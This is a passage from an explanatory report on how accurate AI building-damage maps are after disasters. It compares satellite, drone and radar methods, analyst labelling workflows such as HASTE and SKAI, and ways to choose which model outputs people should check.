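Based on these figures, about 13 facilities were on both lists and 46 were on only one. A planner using the Microsoft list would have sent inspectors to many places not on the Google list. Agreement varied by city, from 0.36 in Antakya, which had the most damage, to 0.05 in İskenderun.

Ramachandran and colleagues then scored areas instead of buildings. They divided the cities into cells of 0.125 square kilometres, calculated the share of damaged buildings in each cell, and counted a facility as likely damaged if its cell was in the worst quarter. Microsoft's sensitivity rose to 71 percent and Google's to 57 percent. Specificity fell to 87 and 84 percent, and kappa rose slightly to 0.38. The Microsoft map correctly flagged two facilities it had previously missed, but produced two more false alarms. Google's correctly flagged one more facility and produced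 four more false alarms.

An area score can help a team choose which neighbourhoods to visit first, but it doesn't show whether a clinic in a badly hit area is itself damaged. The worst-quarter rule selects the worst cells of any city, so in a lightly damaged city it would mark some neighbourhoods that need little help.

### Damage that a satellite image does not show

An intact roof can hide severe damage from above. After an earthquake, a building's floors can drop onto one another while the roof stays in one piece. *The Spatial and Temporal Influence of Cloud Cover on Satellite-Based Emergency Mapping*, a 2019 study of earthquakes, notes that this "pancake" collapse is hard to identify in ordinary optical images.

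Even damage to the roof can be too small to see from a satellite. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared damage labels for 15,814 buildings photographed by both drones and satellites after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. People made all the labels. Each pixel covered about 2 to 5 centimetres on the ground in the drone images and 30 to 80 centimetres in the satellite images. Both sets of labels used the same building outlines and the same scale, from "no damage" through "minor" and "major" to "destroyed". Outlines with no building in them had a separate label.

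The satellite and drone labels differed for 29.02 percent of buildings. Many buildings appeared in several satellite images, and this lowest estimate uses whichever satellite label agreed best with the drone label. The disagreement was 32 percent when the researchers used the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight, and 36 percent when they used the satellite label that agreed least.

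Most of the gap came from damage that people recorded in the drone image but not in the satellite image. Buildings labeled "minor damage" in the drone image were more often labeled "no damage" than "minor damage" in the satellite image. Buildings labeled "major damage" in the drone image were more than twice as likely to receive a lower grade in the satellite image as to receive the same one. The number of destroyed buildings hardly differed between the two sets of labels.

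When Manzini and colleagues compared pairs of satellite images of the same building, the labels differed in only 7.4 percent of cases, so inconsistency among the people reading satellite images cannot account for most of the disagreement between drone and satellite labels. But separate projects produced the two sets of labels, and some of the disagreement may come from differences in how the two groups applied the scale.

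Drone labels are probably more accurate than satellite labels for small roof damage, because the images are sharper. But Manzini and colleagues had no field data and do not claim that either set is correct. Their results also suggest that a 5 percent increase in a model's agreement with satellite labels may have little value, because a sharper image would change almost a third of those labels.

### Rubble and faulty outlines

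Some of the worst errors involve buildings that have completely collapsed. Ramachandran and colleagues looked at satellite images of 50 facilities to find out why the maps went wrong. They judged the damage estimate inaccurate for 11 of them. Six of those 11 appeared to be entirely destroyed, with substantial rubble that one or both models had failed to mark as damage.

One likely reason for the Microsoft map's low sensitivity, and the one Robinson and colleagues give, is that it did not count rubble outside a building's footprint as damage to that building. HASTE now also uses widened outlines, which should catch more of this rubble, but in a dense street they can include a neighbour's rubble and make an intact house look damaged.

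Errors in the outlines were even more common. In 13 of the 50 cases, the Microsoft map had merged several small buildings into one outline. If one of three equal-sized shops in such an outline collapses, about 33 percent of the outline is damaged, which is below the study's 40 percent threshold, so the map shows all three as undamaged. Google's map used a point for each building instead of an outline and separated small shops well, but in 8 cases it put several points on one building, usually a large one. Damage to one wing of a hospital could then make the whole building count as damaged.

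The maps also differed in how many buildings they showed. An average cell of 0.125 square kilometres contained 36 buildings on the Microsoft map and 98 on Google's. This makes the percentages of damaged buildings hard to compare, because a block merged into one building on one map is counted as many buildings on the other.

If a building's footprint is missing, HASTE's first method may still show damage there, because it classifies every pixel. Its newer method scores only known footprints, so a reviewer could not tell from its output that the building had been left out.

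### New places and kinds of damage

Models also become less accurate when a place, sensor or kind of damage is unlike their training data, a problem researchers call domain shift. Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues measured this in *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*, using images from the European satellites Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2, which have pixels about 10 metres wide. They tested the same models twice, first on new images of disasters included in the training data, and then on disasters that were not included.

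The damage score in that study combines the F1 scores for damaged and intact buildings. F1 is a common way to turn precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 score is 1, and low precision or low recall pulls it down sharply. The most complex model, ChangeMamba, scored 0.863 on familiar disasters and 0.780 on new ones. The simple model that Dietrich and colleagues preferred went from 0.831 to 0.799. An organisation that chose between them by their scores on familiar disasters would have picked ChangeMamba, which did worse on new ones.

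Scores fell much further for some kinds of damage than for others when models were tested on a new disaster. A simple model trained on only one Californian wildfire scored 0.868 on another. The same kind of model trained only on Hurricane Michael scored 0.055 on Hurricane Matthew. The Matthew score was 0.385 with a larger training set from many other disasters, and 0.615 when the training data included other images of Matthew. Burnt ground looks similar in many places, but wind damage depends heavily on how people build and roof their houses.

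These figures help explain why Microsoft's lab trains a new model for each scene. This avoids much of the domain shift if the analyst's examples cover the kinds of roof and damage in the area. If all the examples come from concrete houses in the centre, the model still has not been trained on the tin roofs of the suburbs.

### The middle damage grades

Many damage maps sort buildings into several grades, and models are least accurate on the middle ones. Xiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Damage-TriageFormer* with DamageTriage-Bench, a new labelled set of aerial photographs that NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, took after Hurricanes Michael and Helene and the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Trained annotators graded the damage using rules that the researchers had developed with structural engineers. The grades separate roof damage from damage to the structure below because a damaged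 roof may need only a tarpaulin, while a damaged structure needs an engineer.

| Grade | What is visible | Buildings tested | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | No damage | 9,346 | 0.91 |
| Partial roof damage | Under half the roof, nothing below it | 1,561 | 0.47 |
| Total roof damage | Over half the roof, nothing below it | 145 | 0.33 |
| Partial structural damage | Damage below the roof, under half the building | 471 | 0.55 |
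| Total structural collapse | Structural damage to over half the footprint | 999 | 0.84 |

The model classified 82 percent of buildings correctly, while labelling every building undamaged would have achieved 75 percent. It identified 90 percent of the total collapses but only 55 percent of the buildings with total roof damage. It graded 24 percent of the latter as undamaged, 13 percent as partial structural damage and 8 percent as partial roof damage.

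For partial structural damage, the problem is instead poor precision. The model recognised 79 percent of these buildings, but its F1 was low, which implies a precision of about 43 percent. More than half of the buildings with this label therefore belonged in another grade, and an engineering team that used the label as its inspection list would mostly visit buildings in other damage grades.

More training may not raise the score for total roof damage, which stopped improving after the seventh of 30 rounds while the scores for the other grades continued to improve. Xiao and colleagues point to the small number of examples and the lack of clear boundaries between grades. If a storm strips a roof down to its rafters, one annotator could reasonably call it total roof damage and another partial structural damage. A reviewer who overrules the model in such cases may only be replacing one defensible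 grade with another.

The test images also came from the same disasters as the training images. Given Dietrich and colleagues' results, the scores would probably be lower after a new disaster. For the first round of decisions, it makes sense to rely on the two extreme grades and treat everything between them as one group that needs inspection.

### Radar damage maps

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. The World Food Programme (WFP) uses a system called Augmented Building Damage Assessment (ABDA), which compares Sentinel-1 radar images from before and after a disaster and matches the changes to building footprints. According to WFP (2026), ABDA assessed 2.1 million buildings across 150,000 square kilometres after the magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Colombia in August 2026, in less than five hours and for under 20 dollars.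 In the city of Pereira, it marked 8,918 of 81,266 buildings as damaged, or about 11 percent.

WFP sensibly calls the output "possible building damage". Its account includes no error rate or field check for Colombia. Over such a large area, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If the system wrongly marked 1 percent of 2 million intact buildings as damaged, there would be 20,000 false alarms.

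A radar map shows that the echo from a place has changed, and damage is only one possible reason. Many systems look for a loss of coherence, a measure of how closely the echoes before and after match. A collapsed building lowers coherence by scattering the pulses differently, but so does anything else that disturbs the surface. *Generalization of Satellite-Based Building Damage Mapping Across Earthquake Events*, a study covering the 2025 Myanmar and 2026 Venezuela earthquakes, uses a statistical model to separate building damage from landslides and liquefaction, in which shaken wet ground behaves like a liquid. New vegetation or construction between the two satellite passes can also change the echo.

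When volunteers check a radar flag against an ordinary satellite photograph, visible rubble confirms the damage, but they learn little from an intact roof. The roof may be on top of a pancake collapse, which radar can sometimes detect because it views buildings from the side. The radar change may also come from the house next door, since one Sentinel-1 pixel can cover more than one small building. If the team turned to radar because of cloud, there may be no usable photograph.

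Evidence from Turkey suggests that checking a radar map against optical images could make it worse. *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* (Ainscoe, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared several damage maps of the 2023 earthquakes with a very large set of ground observations. The paper's radar maps had an F1 of 0.47, while the maps from very detailed optical images, including one that people had made by eye, scored 0.24, 0.23 and 0.15. If reviewers had removed every radar flag they could not confirm in an optical image, they would probably have deleted many correct ones.

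An F1 of 0.47 is still poor for decisions about single buildings. It could mean, for example, that 47 percent of the flags were correct and that the map showed 47 percent of the damage. The radar maps did better over larger areas, where their damage pattern correlated strongly with the ground observations at every scale from neighbourhoods of about one square kilometre to whole provinces. Radar also covered far more ground in the first ten days, when the detailed optical images covered only 5.4 percent of the area that radar had imaged.

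Dietrich and colleagues had less success with Sentinel data after an earthquake in Mexico, where their damage score was zero. The damaged buildings were small and scattered through dense neighbourhoods, and human interpreters could not see them at 10 metres per pixel either. The researchers used the strength of the radar echoes. They did not use the echoes' coherence, but consider it promising for future work. The radar processing and the heavier damage in Turkey may therefore help explain why the Turkish result was better.

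Reading radar images takes specialist skill, which rules out public crowd mapping, according to the 2019 study of cloud and earthquake mapping. Remote volunteers can check whether a radar map uses accurate building outlines, but someone has to visit the flagged places, or photograph them from close by, to find out whether they are damaged.

### Matching the check to the error

Before Manzini and colleagues compared satellites with drones, a committee reviewed all 33,434 satellite labels that their annotators had made and changed 7,996 of them, or 24 percent, to correct mistakes and apply the damage scale consistently. The review could not recover detail that the satellite had not captured, and the corrected labels still differed from the drone labels for at least 29 percent of buildings.

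Better images have limits too. Manzini and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the US National Academies about Hurricane Laura in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where officials used drone images in place of building inspections. People misjudged the damage, so repairable houses were demolished. The agencies involved decided not to use virtual inspections in future.

Vision-language models, which can describe an image and answer questions about it, may eventually provide a quick second reading. Robinson and colleagues report that one such system, their GeoVision Labeler, distinguished buildings from background with 93 percent accuracy without training for the task. Grading damage is much harder, and they regard it as an open question whether these models can reliably assess fine-grained damage. Even a reliable model would be limited to what the image shows, so it could do only the first group of checks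 in this table.

| Check needed | Error | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Another look at the same image | The model mistook a shadow, vehicle or unfamiliar roof for damage | Whether the roof looks intact |
| Another look at the same image | Rubble fell outside the footprint, so the building went unflagged | Whether the rubble belongs to that building |
| Another look at the same image, with a pre-disaster image beside it | The outline is merged, shifted or missing | Where each building stood and which one is damaged |
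| A better image | Cloud or smoke hid the building | Its visible condition, from a later satellite pass or a low flight |
| A better image | Roof damage is too small for the satellite's pixels | The extent of the roof damage, from a drone or aircraft |
| A field check | Walls, columns or lower floors failed under a whole roof | Whether the building is damaged and safe to enter |
| A field check | The roof is open and the grade depends on the structure below | Whether the owner needs a roofer or an engineer |
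| A field check | The radar echo changed but no damage is visible | Whether the building, a neighbour or the ground caused the change |

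## Deciding whether people guide the model or check its output

People can correct a damage model's visible errors after it has run, or try to prevent them beforehand. In the first design, a model trained on past disasters scores the new scene at once and people check the result. In the second, an analyst labels examples from the new disaster, and a model learns from them before it scores the rest. Labelling first fits the model to the place, but it delays the first map and gives one person's labels far more influence over the result.

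### A ready-made model after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Florida's emergency services used a ready-made model on drone images in 2024. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* how their group at Texas A&M University trained it on six past disasters and tested it on four others. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for five damage labels, was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. A model with that score can help sort buildings, but it makes many mistakes.

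A state drone team flew over rural neighbourhoods while the researchers ran the model remotely. They used it to score 222 buildings after Hurricane Debby and 193 after Hurricane Helene. Scoring all 415 took about 18 minutes, or 2.6 seconds per building. The researchers inspected every output by hand before it went to emergency managers. They did not measure how accurate the maps were or whether the maps improved anyone's decisions.

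Those 18 minutes were a tiny part of the wait. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in a companion paper, *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System*, that the images took about a day to reach the computer that ran the model. The field teams had weak connections and more urgent uses for them. During Helene, someone carried one finished image to the emergency managers in person, and the researchers could not run the model on it until the drone teams had left the field.

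Weak connections also made one of the maps unusable. At Dekle Beach, the field team shrank the image to send it sooner, so each pixel covered about 25 centimetres, compared with less than 2 at Mayo, the other Helene site. The researchers judged the model's output invalid and withheld it. When they later ran the model on the full-size image, 82.6 percent of the buildings received a different label. The 193 Helene buildings seem to include those at Dekle Beach, because the data volume given for them equals the two sites' combined total. If so, emergency managers received results for fewer than 415 buildings.

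Building outlines were also misaligned with the Dekle Beach image. The researchers made 13 manual adjustments to realign 46 outlines, which changed 39.1 percent of the labels. The deployment paper calls that a performance loss of at least 39.1 percent, but some of the changes may not have been corrections. In the earlier test on four disasters, misaligned outlines lowered the macro F1 only from 0.554 to 0.524.

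The group also trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies to use the system's results. The practitioners asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model. They mostly wanted to know whether the output would fit into their existing work. Fit had already been a problem during Debby, when the emergency operations centre's only mapping specialist was soon overloaded, so the researchers added spreadsheets and PDF files with street addresses. Of the 21 practitioners who answered a survey after the training, 9 expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said maybe and 1 said no. Manzini and colleagues conclude that developers need measures closer to what operators care about, such as faster and better decisions. Their experience also suggests that a review team can't count on the map's users to question its accuracy.

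The researchers regard human oversight as the only practical safeguard for now, because every disaster produces images unlike the training data. In 2024 they provided that oversight themselves, but they will not be available for every storm. Manzini and Gottron report in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that the system has since become CLARKE, a package that runs offline on an ordinary laptop. It can assess 2,000 houses in roughly 7 minutes, according to a Texas A&M course description (2025). The university and the drone team still install and run it, while emergency managers learn to interpret the results and recognise the system's weaknesses. Running the model beside the drone team should remove most of the day's delay.

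Checking every result was feasible in Florida because there were only 415 buildings, which one person can review in about 70 minutes at 10 seconds each. At the same rate, the 110,000 footprints on Microsoft's map of Black River, Jamaica, would take one person more than 300 hours. On a map that size, it makes sense to spend some of that time improving the model first.

### Training on the new disaster with HASTE

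Even a few labels from the new disaster can help. *BRIGHT* (2025), which introduced a large set of labelled disaster images, tested models on disasters left out of their training. The best model scored 39.38 percent with no labels from the new disaster and 43.23 percent with a small number. These scores are mean intersection over union, which is the area that the model and the reference both assign to a class, divided by the area that either assigns to it, averaged over all classes. The improvement is small, and full training reached only about 50 percent, according to Cioppa and colleagues.

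Microsoft's HASTE goes further and trains a separate model for every scene. The analyst chooses between two methods.

In **Method 1**, Microsoft's usual procedure, the analyst outlines examples of damaged buildings, intact buildings and background. About 100 outlines were enough in Rolling Fork, where Robinson and colleagues used an earlier version of the method. HASTE ignores unlabelled pixels during training. It also adds a strip of background a few metres wide around each labelled building so the model learns where buildings end.

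Training means adjusting the model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Robinson and colleagues define it, in plain terms, as:

loss = average error on the labelled pixels + average damage probability in areas marked undamaged

The error on a labelled pixel is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90 percent and 2.3 when it is 10 percent, so confident mistakes produce very large errors.

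The second term is an optional penalty for false alarms. An analyst who can see that a hillside suburb is intact but has no time to outline its houses can draw one rough polygon around it, without separating roofs from roads and gardens. If the model gives the pixels inside an average damage probability of 30 percent, the penalty adds 0.30 to the loss, and training pushes that average towards zero. The analyst must be sure that the whole area is intact, because if the polygon includes a few collapsed houses, the model learns to ignore damage that looks like theirs.

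The trained model then classifies the whole scene, and HASTE computes each footprint's damage fraction, the share of its valid pixels marked as damaged. Someone still has to decide what fraction counts as damaged. A house at 30 percent would count as damaged under the Rolling Fork rule, which required only that some part be marked, but not under the 40 percent threshold in the study of Turkish health facilities.

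One round of Method 1 takes an hour or two, while **Method 2** takes seconds because it trains only a very small model. A general-purpose vision model converts each patch of the image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. HASTE then averages the lists for the patches inside each building's footprint to give the building a single list, called an embedding. Similar-looking buildings should have similar embeddings.

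The analyst now clicks on buildings and labels them. After at least three labels in at least two classes, the browser fits a logistic regression, which gives each number in the embedding a weight:

score = (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + … + a constant

probability of damage = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 means a 50 percent probability of damage, and a score of 2 means about 88 percent. The fitting procedure searches for weights that give the labelled damaged buildings positive scores and the labelled intact ones negative scores. It also adds a small penalty, 0.005 times the sum of the squared weights, to discourage extreme scores based on a few labels.

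HASTE refits the model and rescores the buildings on screen each time the analyst adds a label. A laptop with ordinary built-in graphics can score about 100,000 buildings a second, so the analyst immediately sees how the label changed the map. But Method 2 scores only buildings with known footprints, and if a footprint is out of place, the embedding represents the wrong patch of ground.

### How many labels Method 2 needs

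Robinson and colleagues tested Method 2 on xBD, a public collection of 850,736 building annotations from past disasters (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019). For each disaster, they trained a classifier on a random share of the available labels and tested it on scenes kept out of training. They repeated this with five random draws.

Their measure was macro ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen damaged building higher than a randomly chosen intact one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. "Macro" means that each disaster counts equally in the average, however many buildings it has.

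| Model | 1% of labels | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-SAT embeddings | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 | not tested |
| DINOv2 embeddings (small version) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 | not tested |
| MOSAIKS embeddings | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | not tested |
| ResNet-50, a conventional network | 0.77 | not tested | not tested | 0.88 |

One percent of the labels was a few dozen buildings per disaster, which one person can label in a few minutes. Using 50 percent instead raised the best score by only 0.08. An analyst short of time should therefore probably stop labelling fairly early and spend the remaining time checking the map.

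The best figure came from a setup that differs from HASTE's defaults. By default, HASTE uses MOSAIKS embeddings, which rely on random features and scored only 0.70 with 1 percent of the labels. The platform also supports DINOv2, which is the better option for analysts who can choose. The experiments also summarised each footprint in more detail than HASTE's usual average.

With a tenth of the labels, classifiers trained on the best embeddings outperformed a ResNet-50 trained on all the labels. But the researchers trained one ResNet-50 for all the disasters and a separate classifier on the embeddings for each disaster, so some of the advantage may come from fitting each disaster separately. That would still support labelling the new disaster first.

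Real responses will probably be harder than the test. Building footprints line up with the images better in xBD than in most responses. Annotators and experts had also reviewed xBD's labels in two rounds, while an analyst in a hurry may get some wrong. The test also reduced four damage grades to two. ROC-AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show how many flags will be false once someone sets a threshold. Where damage is rare, most of them could be false. Robinson and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and have not yet run a matching test of Method 1, which they used for their published maps of Jamaica and Madagascar.

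### SKAI and UN Global Pulse's DISHA programme

SKAI, the damage model that Google Research developed with the World Food Programme, originally used the second design. According to Cioppa and colleagues, its developers trained the first version on a few labelled buildings and many unlabelled ones, partly because they expected models trained only on past disasters to do worse on new ones. UNOSAT now uses SKAI through DISHA, a programme led by UN Global Pulse, and combines both designs. A ready-made model produces the first heatmap, and a second model learns from analysts' labels.

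In their tests, Bromley and colleagues found a sevenfold gain in area and a sixfold gain in speed. The speed figure refers to a first directional finding, not a complete building-by-building assessment, so the two gains cannot be multiplied into a 42-fold gain in productivity. Both figures come from the tool's producers and describe its first version.

The tests also showed that SKAI's accuracy depends on the sample analysts supply. Accuracy reached 0.75 or more with a large sample balanced between damaged and undamaged buildings, and more damaged examples improved it further. The best models needed at least 500 examples of each class. If 2 percent of a city's buildings are damaged, an analyst who picked buildings at random would have to look at about 25,000 to find 500 damaged ones.

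DISHA avoids most of that work through stratified sampling, which means dividing the buildings into groups and drawing some from each. If the groups are based on the first model's damage scores, analysts can take many examples from the areas with the highest scores. They should also take some from areas with low scores, because otherwise a kind of damage that the first model misses may never enter the sample, and the second model will not learn to detect it. A small disaster may not have 500 damaged buildings, in which case checking every building by hand may be better.

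UNOSAT has activated the tool 11 times since late 2025, including for Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica. According to UN Global Pulse, the team assigned preliminary scores to more than 385,000 buildings across 3,776 square kilometres there. UN Global Pulse reports that the results closely matched manual assessments after allowing for the model's tendency to detect mainly severe damage and destruction, so the match may not be as close for moderate damage. Labelling is now optional, so analysts can also use the tool as a ready-made model and train it further only if the first results are poor.

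On SKAI's GitHub page, the developers claim more broadly that it matched expert assessments for 85 to 98 percent of buildings in many past disasters. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common damage was, because even a map that flags no buildings scores well where damage is rare.

### How a mistaken label spreads

A model is most likely to repeat an analyst's labelling mistake across a whole scene when the mistake involves local building types, because construction materials and styles affect how both intact and damaged buildings look from above, as Cioppa and colleagues point out.

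In a hypothetical town of 20,000 houses, many families build one storey at a time, and about 3,000 houses have an unfinished top floor with bare columns and no roof. An earthquake damages 1,000 other houses. A well-trained model finds 800 of them and raises 200 false alarms, so its precision is 80 percent. If an analyst who has never seen such houses labels several unfinished floors as collapsed roofs, the model might flag 2,100 of the 3,000 unfinished houses as well. It would still find the 800 damaged houses, but its precision would fall to 800 ÷ 3,100, or about 26 percent.

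The opposite mistake, labelling damage as background, is more dangerous. A mud-brick house can collapse into a low mound the colour of the yard around it. If the analyst labels such mounds as background, the model may miss collapsed houses in every mud-brick neighbourhood. Reviewers who check only flagged buildings would not see them.

HASTE's accuracy report might not reveal either mistake, because it relies on image-based validation. If the analyst who mistook unfinished floors for damage also labels the validation sample, the map and the sample will share the error and the reported precision will look good. A second person should label the sample, preferably one who knows the area's buildings.

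Adding more labellers doesn't make up for knowledge they all lack. *Disaster mapping from satellites* (2021) describes a damage model built mainly from labels that volunteers contributed during live responses in the Caribbean. Combining several people's answers can cancel out careless mistakes, but if most volunteers mistake an unfinished floor for a collapsed one, the majority answer will be wrong too.

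Someone who knows the local building types should help choose the labels, even if they have no experience reading damage from images. Before labelling starts, the analyst and the local contributor can look through a pre-disaster image together and list the common types, including those that look damaged when intact. The analyst then labels intact and damaged examples of each type. The local contributor should also check any large area the analyst wants to mark as undamaged, since one polygon there can affect the results for the whole scene.

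Method 2 makes some of these mistakes easier to catch. If one click turns every unfinished house on the screen red, the analyst can remove the label and ask about it. With Method 1, the analyst would discover the same problem an hour or two later. Robinson and colleagues also found in early experiments that, when labels are few, labeling buildings with very different embeddings works better than labeling buildings at random. That should help cover more building types, but a person still has to know what each one is.

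### Choosing a design

A team can often start by checking a ready-made model's output, then switch to labelling examples to guide the model if needed. Running the model and looking at a few streets of each building type takes only minutes. People can correct scattered errors, but if the model gets a whole roof type or neighbourhood wrong, labelling will probably be faster than correcting each building.

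Speed alone is a poor reason to stay with a ready-made model. At Dekle Beach the model ran quickly, but the map was unusable because the image was too coarse for the model. Manzini and Gottron report more generally that models trained on one source of imagery fail to transfer to others. Having people label images first also depends on infrastructure. HASTE's Method 2 runs its scoring in the browser but gets the images and embeddings from a server, and SKAI's open-source version requires a Google Cloud project. An analyst elsewhere with a good connection can do the labelling, provided the images can be sent out of the disaster area.

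| | Run a ready-made model and check the result | Label the new disaster first |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Responders need a first map within minutes of the image arriving | There are a few minutes for labelling in HASTE's Method 2, or an hour or two per round in Method 1 |
| Novelty of the disaster | The building types and damage resemble the training data | The building types or damage are unfamiliar, or the ready-made model fails on a whole group of buildings |
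| Imagery | The sensor and pixel size match the training images | The sensor or pixel size is different, but an analyst can still see the damage |
| Connectivity | The field team has little or no connection and can run the model on a laptop | The analyst can reach the platform, and someone can send it the full-size images |
| Staff | Someone can recognise an unusable result, and there are enough people to check the buildings that matter | An analyst can label damage, someone who knows the local buildings can advise, and a second person can label the validation sample |

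## Choosing which results people should check

Few teams can check every building on a large map, so they have to choose. Most would start with the buildings the model flagged as damaged, since responders will act on those. Checking them removes false alarms but doesn't find damaged buildings the model missed.

Suppose a region has 100 health facilities, 30 of them damaged. A model maps the damage with 43 percent sensitivity and 94 percent specificity, the same as Microsoft's map of Turkish health facilities.

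| | Damaged | Undamaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 66 | 83 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A reviewer who checks all 17 flags correctly removes four false alarms. This raises precision from 76 to 100 percent, but recall stays at 43 percent because 17 damaged facilities are among the 83 that were not flagged. The recall estimate is very uncertain. The number of missed facilities would be 27 at the low end of its confidence interval (10 percent) and 5 at the high end (82 percent).

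In this example, a reviewer is almost as likely to find an error by checking an unflagged facility as by checking a flagged one. About 24 percent of the flags are wrong (4 of 17), and about 20 percent of the unflagged facilities are damaged (17 of 83). But most ordinary houses are intact, so a reviewer might have to check 50 or 100 unflagged houses to find one damaged house that the model missed.

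### How FEMA narrowed the search after Hurricane Ian

FEMA had to choose which structures people should check after Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022. Its Geospatial Damage Assessments combine imagery with models of a disaster's impact, and FEMA's *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs* sets a 72-hour target for understanding the full extent of the damage. After Ian, the model cut the number of structures needing human review from over one million to 77,000, according to OECD's *Geospatial Damage Assessments (GDA) model*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools.

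The analysts' workload helps explain why FEMA wanted a filter. Before machine learning, an analyst could assess about 100 buildings an hour, according to Dewberry's *Geospatial Damage Assessments* (2021), a post by an engineering firm that produces such assessments. At that pace, a million structures would take 10,000 hours of work, which would require about 139 analysts working day and night for the full 72 hours. Assessing 77,000 structures in the same time would require 11 analysts.

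But presumably nobody looked at the other 900,000-plus structures. If only 1 percent of them were damaged, the filter missed over 9,000 damaged structures. For comparison, FEMA's *Hurricane Ian* (2023) reports that 56,000 remote assessments identified 24,000 homes with visible damage. It's unclear why FEMA's 56,000 differs from the OECD's 77,000, and neither account estimates how much damage the filter missed.

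The model's inputs included wind speeds and the hurricane's path, so it was probably most likely to miss damage outside the expected danger zone, such as damage from a tornado at the storm's edge. In GovCIO Media & Research's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA’s Disaster Response*, FEMA officials say they use aerial images to confirm or refute their impact models. To find damage the model missed, someone has to look at images of places where it predicted little damage.

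### Four ways to spend review time

| What people check | What they find | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged buildings | False alarms | All the damage that the model left unflagged |
| Buildings where the model is unsure | False alarms and missed damage close to the model's threshold | Errors where the model gave a very high or very low probability of damage |
| Sites where an error would cost most, such as hospitals, bridges and shelters | False alarms and missed damage at those sites | Errors everywhere else, and important sites that nobody listed |
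| A random sample of unflagged buildings | An estimate of how much damage the map missed | Most of the missed buildings themselves |

A team should usually combine these methods. The best mix depends on how well each one works in practice and how many hours it takes.

### Checking where the model is unsure

If a model flags every building with a damage probability of at least 50 percent, it won't flag a house at 48 percent, although it scores that house almost the same as one at 52 percent. Reviewers who check everything between, say, 30 and 70 percent will catch some errors on both sides of the threshold.

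Researchers use the same idea in active learning, where software picks the examples that a person should label next to improve the model. Robinson and colleagues plan to add such suggestions to HASTE. One option is to start with buildings that look very different from one another, then switch to ones the classifier is unsure about once it has enough labels. That order makes sense because a model's probabilities are unreliable when it has learned from only ten buildings.

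This approach fails when a model is confidently wrong. A model that mistakes unfinished top floors for collapsed roofs may give thousands of intact houses a damage probability of 95 percent, and reviewers would check none of them.

Xu, Reisi Gahrooei and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling for Automated Post-Disaster Rapid Damage Assessment*, tested a more elaborate version, designed to tell a drone which building to inspect next. After each inspection, the system updates its damage estimates and calculates a priority for every candidate building:

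priority = −|probability of serious damage − 0.5| + τ × uncertainty − λ × (distance from the drone)²

The first term is highest when the probability is 50 percent. The second favours buildings that the earlier inspections give little information about, and the third discourages long flights. The weights τ and λ control how much uncertainty and distance matter.

Xu and colleagues tried this on a simulated tsunami in Seaside, Oregon, with 1,000 buildings, of which the system knew the damage to only 10 at the start. They compared it with random selection, using both their own statistical model and a simpler one. These are the results after 100 rounds of sampling, with travel in the study's own units:

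| How the system chose buildings | Accuracy, new model | Travel, new model | Accuracy, simpler model | Travel, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty and distance | 85% | 45 | 77% | 33 |
| Uncertainty only | 83% | 64 | 75% | 46 |
| At random | 82% | 78 | 81% | 82 |

The clearest benefit was less travel, which would matter for drone or field surveys. People checking images on a screen don't travel, so for them the relevant comparison is 83 percent against 82 percent, a difference smaller than the reported variation in either result. With the simpler model, random selection was 4 to 6 points more accurate than the adaptive methods. Choosing uncertain buildings therefore seems to work only if the model estimates its own uncertainty well, which a team can't assume in a new disaster. The study also used simulated damage, so it doesn't show how well the method would work in a real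 town.

When reviewers calculate a map's accuracy, they should leave out the buildings they checked because the model was uncertain about them. Those buildings are harder to classify than average, so including them will make the whole map look less accurate than it is.

### Checking where an error would cost most

A mistake about the only hospital in a district matters far more than a mistake about one house. A simple way to account for this is to multiply the chance that a result is wrong by the cost of the error:

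priority = probability that the result is wrong × cost of the error

Suppose a team decides that missing a damaged hospital is as bad as missing 50 damaged houses. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model wrongly left a hospital unflagged, the hospital's priority is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. A house with a 50 percent chance of error has a priority of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so reviewers check the hospital first even though the model is probably right about it.

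For the most important sites, it's simpler to check all of them and ignore the flags. One analyst could spend a minute on each of the 492 health facilities in the Turkish study and finish in about eight hours.

The weak point is the list of sites, which can be incomplete or out of date. Bridges have no building footprint, so somebody has to add them by hand, and the base map won't show that a school opened as a shelter yesterday. Population data have gaps too. NAPSG Foundation's *Blue Sky Hurricane Prep QA* (2026), a record of questions put to US emergency mapping specialists, includes one about Las Vegas, where visitors may add up to a million people to the usual population. The answer was that commonly used population data represent tourists poorly. A team that ranks districts by resident population could therefore put a full hotel district near the bottom of its list.

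A team with a short list also has time to look for better pictures. According to NAPSG Foundation, FEMA can assess drone footage that a member of the public has posted on YouTube. A team could reasonably search for such footage of a dozen hospitals, but not of 60,000 houses.

### Sampling the unflagged buildings

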